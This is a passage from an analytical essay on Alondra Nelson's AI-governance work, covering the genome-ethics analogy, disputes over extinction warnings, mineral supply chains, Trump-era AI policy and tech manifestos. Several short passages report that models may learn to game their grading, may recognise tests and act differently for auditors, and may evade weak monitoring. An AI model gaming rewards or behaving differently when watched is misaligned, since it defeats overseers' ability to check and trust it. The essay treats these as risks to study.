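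She told Green that the programme proved its worth when a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos. Years of discussion had prepared the international community to say almost at once that this was wrong, she said, whereas people are still arguing about whether to blame the chatbot after a chatbot-related suicide. This is an odd example of success, because the condemnation came after the babies were born, as Nelson half admits when she says that "we didn't stop it". Most people would probably also have been appalled without those years of discussion.

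People who study the programme also disagree about its record. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025), a short survey in a genetics journal, calls the programme's policy impact "controversial" after 35 years. Some geneticists resented it from the beginning as a waste of research money, or as welfare for bioethicists.

Nelson describes thick alignment more as a long conversation than as a procedure, but the companion chatbot gives some idea of what a developer would have to do. Before training was finished, the company would find out how teenagers talk to such systems, and bring in psychologists, parents and some teenagers while the design could still change. Together they would have to decide, for example, whether the chatbot should alert a parent if a 15-year-old mentions suicide, which could save one child and endanger another whose parent is the problem. Engineers would then train the chatbot to follow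 that decision and test it over weeks of conversation. After launch, somebody would watch for unexpected uses and would need the authority to withdraw the product.

A careful company might already do much of this. Nelson leaves open the harder questions of who makes the final decision when participants disagree and who can delay a launch. She does not want to rely on legislation, partly because she doubts that the United States would pass any, and appeals instead to companies' interest in being trusted. She told Green that distrust is a "choke point" for the industry. But large numbers of people have continued to adopt AI while telling pollsters that they distrust it, so the commercial pressure may be weaker than she hopes.

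AI also differs from the genome project in who funds it. Congress could reserve part of the genome budget for ethics because it was paying for the research. The Energy Department's ethics programme, the smaller of the two, received 3% of the department's genome spending. Private companies pay for most AI development, and no official can set aside a share of their budgets without a new law.

Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), a post on a University of Nottingham blog, welcomes Nelson's column but lists private control and the speed of development among the obstacles. Its less familiar concern is that the public may end up consulted only about the interface, because developers build values into AI through mathematics that most people cannot follow, whereas anyone can roughly picture gene editing. This last worry seems overstated. Airline passengers can demand safe planes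 without understanding metal fatigue, though they need an inspector they trust.

### Whether to talk about extinction

Nelson has criticised the attention given to existential risk several times. In February 2024, she, Angwin and Palta contrasted the small errors in their test with "spectacular hypothetical harms", and complained that some prominent safety efforts dwelt on future models at the expense of plans for present dangers. Two years later she told Green that public distrust came partly from "releasing a product and then saying, we're all going to be extinct". She said scientists had thrown that story at the public without thinking about what it might unleash. The dangers she names at the start of her May 2026 essay *Field Theory* are inequality, political instability, and the loss of human autonomy, judgment and accountability.

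These claims are about the effects of the warnings, not whether the warnings are true. Nelson has also worked with people who believe the warnings, and she told Green that part of the working group's purpose was to bring them together with other camps.

The evidence so far is against the claim that extinction talk crowds out attention to present harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments didn't measure where legislators and foundations put their time and money, which Nelson has more reason to care about. On distrust, she pointed Green to polls by Pew and Edelman. Such polls can show that distrust is high but not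 what causes it, since fears about jobs and children would produce the same numbers.

Safety researchers reply more bluntly that the danger may be real and close. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, some public distrust is healthy, and it would be irresponsible to keep quiet to protect confidence in the product.

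One expert's forecast is not strong evidence, even from an expert this well placed. The evaluation group METR provides stronger evidence in its October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The low estimate therefore depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which AI companies are working hard to improve.

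This is also a problem for audits of the kind Metaxa describes. Measuring outputs from outside works well when the system cannot behave differently for the auditor, as with a kidney formula. But a capable model may recognise a test, as the working group warned in 2023. METR's judgment depended partly on material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. That material led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Thick alignment does not solve this problem either, because a society could deliberate for years about the values it wants in an AI and still be unable to check whether a particular model has them.

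None of this makes the present harms less urgent. METR found that the assurances were poor, not that a takeover is likely, whereas the wrong registration deadline in Nevada was an actual error. The two camps mainly disagree about how much to do before the evidence is available.

In July 2025 Nelson and 19 other researchers, including her working-group colleagues Bommasani and Venkatasubramanian, took a quite moderate position on that question in a *Science* paper about how evidence should guide AI policy. They followed an international scientific report in treating scams, bias and privacy violations as harms that AI already causes. They grouped loss of control with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as risks for which the evidence was partial but possibly growing and experts made very different predictions. They did not see this as a reason to wait, and pointed out that tobacco companies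 had used scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation of products that were killing people.

To produce evidence sooner, they proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers from lawsuits and track harms after launch. Most of these measures would help an election official as much as METR. They also suggested that people who disagree about whether a danger will materialise could agree in advance on what to do if it did, as governments already do with disaster plans. They left writing such rules to future work.

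## Who holds power over AI: mineral supply chains, Trump's federal policy and technology manifestos

The lab's work on the political economy of AI is about decisions such as what to build, where to put data centres and who supplies the metal. People make these decisions before anyone tests a model or applies rules to chatbots. In June 2025 the lab held a workshop on the minerals in AI hardware. In January 2026 Nelson argued in *Science* that the Trump administration controls AI much more than it admits. A newer project, SINAI, studies the stories people tell about AI.

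### From a Congolese mine to a battery room

Engineers describe AI as a "stack", with chips at the bottom, data centres in the middle and applications on top. In *RARE/EARTH*, her opening remarks at a public event the day before the workshop, Nelson (2025) argued that the stack starts much further down. She included mines, water, land and the workers in Africa and Asia who label training data. Much of this is in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). On the Institute for Advanced Study's *AI and Geopolitics* page, the lab concludes that these countries are indispensable to AI and that AI governance has to cover the whole supply chain.

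About three-quarters of the world's cobalt supply comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese firms with state-backed finance often avoid the risks of exploration by buying established mining projects. Tenke Fungurume, a huge copper and cobalt mine, passed from an American company to a Chinese one in 2016.

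Most of the cobalt then goes to China for refining. Nelson put China's share of cobalt refining at 90% and, in a later talk, its share of rare earth processing at 60%. The International Energy Agency puts them at roughly 80% and 90%, but China dominates both by either estimate. Refined cobalt goes into lithium-ion batteries, some of which keep data centre servers running for a few minutes if the grid fails.

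AI hardware depends on mined minerals, but it is unclear how much cobalt mining AI causes. Electric cars and consumer electronics take most of the world's cobalt, and many data centres use lead-acid batteries or a lithium type that contains no cobalt. Carayannis and colleagues give no figure for AI's share. They acknowledge that data on AI's minerals are limited and leave the mapping to future research.

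Nelson had better numbers for copper, saying that one large data centre needs over a thousand tons and that AI data centres will require an extra million tons by 2030. Even an extra million tons every year would add only about 4% to the roughly 23 million tons that mines produce annually. That is a lot of copper, but "supercycle", a word she borrowed from market analysts, seems too strong for AI alone.

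The workshop report's weakest claim is about waste. Participants said that data centres and GPUs, the processors that run most AI, often need replacing every two to three years, and that people burn the old chips because recovering the minerals doesn't pay. Carayannis and colleagues cite no source for this. Data centre buildings last for decades, and large cloud companies assume in their accounts that servers last about five or six years. None of the 23 participants listed a chipmaker or mining company as an affiliation, which may be why nobody corrected the figure.

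### Rules that nobody enforces

The participants thought mining had plenty of rules and standards but lacked enforcement. One scholar of Congo's mines said that early transparency schemes there had largely failed for this reason. The participants thought the International Monetary Fund had more success when it threatened to suspend a $300 million loan because Congo had not disclosed a contract. They concluded that transparency works only when backed by law, and that communities near the mines should help design the rules.

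They treated Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act as a leading example of weak enforcement. It requires companies to investigate and report whether they use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. But the section does not cover cobalt, so even perfect enforcement would not help cobalt miners.

Several participants argued that countries gain real leverage only when they refine minerals as well as mine them. They could then, for instance, charge more for military uses than for public goods. Others replied that separate prices would be hard to enforce because the same AI model can serve both. Congo, which has three-quarters of the cobalt supply, suspended exports in February 2025, and the price rose steeply. A country with that large a share apparently has leverage even without refineries, though it gives up export income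 during the suspension.

As ideas for further work, participants also suggested pressuring the boards of companies registered in rich countries, setting up "observatories" to monitor data centres, and slowing decisions down, as Norway did to avoid the usual troubles of resource-rich countries. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which protects speakers' anonymity, and Carayannis and colleagues do not present their summary as a consensus.

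The best objection came from participants who doubted that AI was to blame, since land grabs and exploitation in mining are much older and would probably continue if AI slowed down. This seems right for cobalt, and Congo needs better mining law more than it needs AI law. The case for AI governance is much stronger at data centres, where AI is clearly the cause. A regulator could deal directly with the problem Nelson described in Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood in Memphis founded by formerly enslaved people, where Elon Musk's xAI was running 35 gas turbines without the required pollution controls.

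### Regulation by another name

China's hold on refining has also made minerals a concern of the White House. Nelson sees Trump's tariffs, export controls and bilateral deals as partly an attempt to get around China's hold. She includes the 2025 agreement between Rwanda and Congo, which was officially about ending their conflict but which she considers a minerals deal. Her argument in "The mirage of AI deregulation" (*Science*, January 15, 2026) rests partly on these policies, and she explained it a week later in Data & Society's panel discussion *One Year Later* (2026).

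Nelson starts from the Trump administration's claim that it is removing Biden's rules so that innovation can flourish. She accepts that it has cut rules. It has also weakened agencies that policed AI under ordinary law, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was looking at discrimination by hiring software.

Nelson argues that the federal government has cut formal rules on AI without governing it less, which she calls a "rearrangement" of regulation. The government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controls chip exports, decides which foreign researchers get visas and which research gets money, and keeps trying to stop states from making their own AI rules.

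Nelson's main worry is accountability. An agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and defend the result in court. The government didn't have to do any of that before buying shares in Intel. She said people who believe the government is deregulating AI stop paying attention, when it is still intervening through boardrooms, embassies and visa offices.

Regulation usually means a general rule, published in advance, that applies to everyone in the same position and carries a penalty. Export controls easily fit that definition, although Nelson says none of her examples is regulation in the textbook sense. Her argument about accountability is stronger, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

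The Intel stake doesn't fit. The government took a stake of about 10% and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which puts no obligation on Intel's competitors. Visa restrictions and research cuts affect AI, but the administration has applied them well beyond AI. If they count as AI governance, so does much of what any government does.

Much of this would be better called "industrial policy," but Nelson's point about accountability doesn't depend on the name. She does overstate the point. She said these tools escape judicial review, but importers' challenge to Trump's tariffs had reached the Supreme Court by November 2025, and researchers had sued over cancelled grants. She also said that no administration in the last generation had intervened so aggressively on any issue, but the government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. The Biden administration imposed the first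 broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022, while Nelson worked in the White House.

Later events supported her argument. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described how the White House was shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the government's go-ahead before the wide release of their latest models. By then, the administration's approach had also included threats of export controls, licensing requirements, and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. Giving a go-ahead before release is far closer to regulation than taking a stake in Intel is, but without clear rules, neither rival companies nor the public can tell what a company must do to get one.

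Nelson has objected to the changes in research funding, and in May 2025 she resigned from the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. She explained in *Time* that the board's advice had lost its meaning and that staff of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency could reject grants that experts had already vetted. *The administration is attacking America's opportunity engine*, her op-ed for *The Hill*, criticised Trump's 2026 budget. It called public investment in science a "social contract" and credited it with defeating polio and laying the groundwork for the internet.

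### One rule for fifty states

Preemption, federal action that overrides state law, is the tool on Nelson's list that most directly targets rules made by others. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew her support, according to *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

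In December Trump signed an executive order that he had promoted as "One Rule". DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026* sets out what he told officials to do:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary was to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national policy, and withhold some broadband funding from those states.
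- Officials were to develop a national framework for Congress that would preempt state laws.

In the order, Trump singled out Colorado's AI act, which had borrowed the term "algorithmic discrimination" from the Blueprint. He claimed the act might force AI models to produce false results. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order and needs Congress or a court to do it.

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules burden companies and put American leadership in AI at risk, especially against China. Outside the administration, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer urged Congress to take preemption seriously in *Lawfare* in May 2025, when state legislatures were considering about a thousand AI bills. There is also a democratic argument for preemption. A company cannot easily build a separate model for California, so its legislators may end up making rules for people in Ohio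 who never voted for them.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* criticizes the order but grants that the administration has a point about the patchwork of state laws. At least 38 states had passed some kind of AI law by late 2025. But this argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one, and Trump set out to challenge them before he had a replacement. The cost of complying with state laws also varies a great deal. California's SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers, which they can easily afford.

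Nelson rejects the idea that rules and innovation conflict. In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025), she argued that governments can apply existing laws to AI, write new ones where necessary, and revise them as the technology changes. She pointed to the government's standards institute, which issues its voluntary AI risk framework in numbered versions, like software.

She uses Uber as a warning, because it entered American cities while arguing that taxi law did not apply to it. She concludes that the gap between law and technology is partly a business strategy. The example convincingly explains why the law lags, but it doesn't show that governance helps innovation, since Uber grew enormous while avoiding the rules. Utah supports her case better. Drivers there faced fines until Uber and Lyft met state requirements for insurance and background checks, and the service survived. The state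 set those requirements without federal help.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for Congress. Five of its seven parts call for new federal action on issues such as child safety and AI-enabled fraud, according to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This partly answers the complaint about a vacuum and fits Nelson's view that the administration is not simply deregulating. But Chmura (2026) reported in *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation* that the framework had no binding rules and that federal and state legislators were still in conflict in April. Chmura thought the result was more uncertainty for organisations, which a single rule was supposed to end. By that summer, the largest developers also had to work out what would satisfy officials in Washington.

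### Reading manifestos

Participants in the minerals workshop used the term "weaponized temporality" for stories that make AI seem too urgent to debate. They thought such stories made governments afraid of being left behind, and so more willing to give up land, water and power. The SINAI project addresses this kind of narrative. It seems to have published nothing under its own name so far, so the best guide to it is a talk Nelson gave on October 22, 2026. Hendrix and Tucker (2026) published the transcript as *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, the first in a series on ideas "upstream" of policy.

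*Manifestos, policy and who owns the future* (Stewart-Weeks, 2026) summarises the central argument of the conversation, which was about who owns the future and how people and movements try to shape it. According to that argument, manifestos are a form of manipulation, traditionally written by people without power and now by very powerful people too. Stewart-Weeks's examples are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The argument also describes policymaking, at its best, as an open contest over what the future should be, and so an act of imagination.

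This contrast is overstated, because the Blueprint was also a non-binding document in which people with power described a future they wanted. It differed mainly in that it followed a year of limited consultation. A better test of a manifesto is whether the people it affects can respond to it. Nelson's complaint about the Intel stake is likewise that the people affected had no chance to respond.

A manifesto is good evidence of the future its authors want other people to expect, but it doesn't reliably predict what a government will do. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation might kill the AI industry, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". That language suggested the government would stay out of the way, but eighteen months later companies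 were getting its approval before releasing their models.

To show that a manifesto changed policy, SINAI would need evidence like the footnotes that link the working group to NTIA's report. Drafts, meetings, appointments and records of political spending would also help. Thiel gave about $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything in a manifesto.
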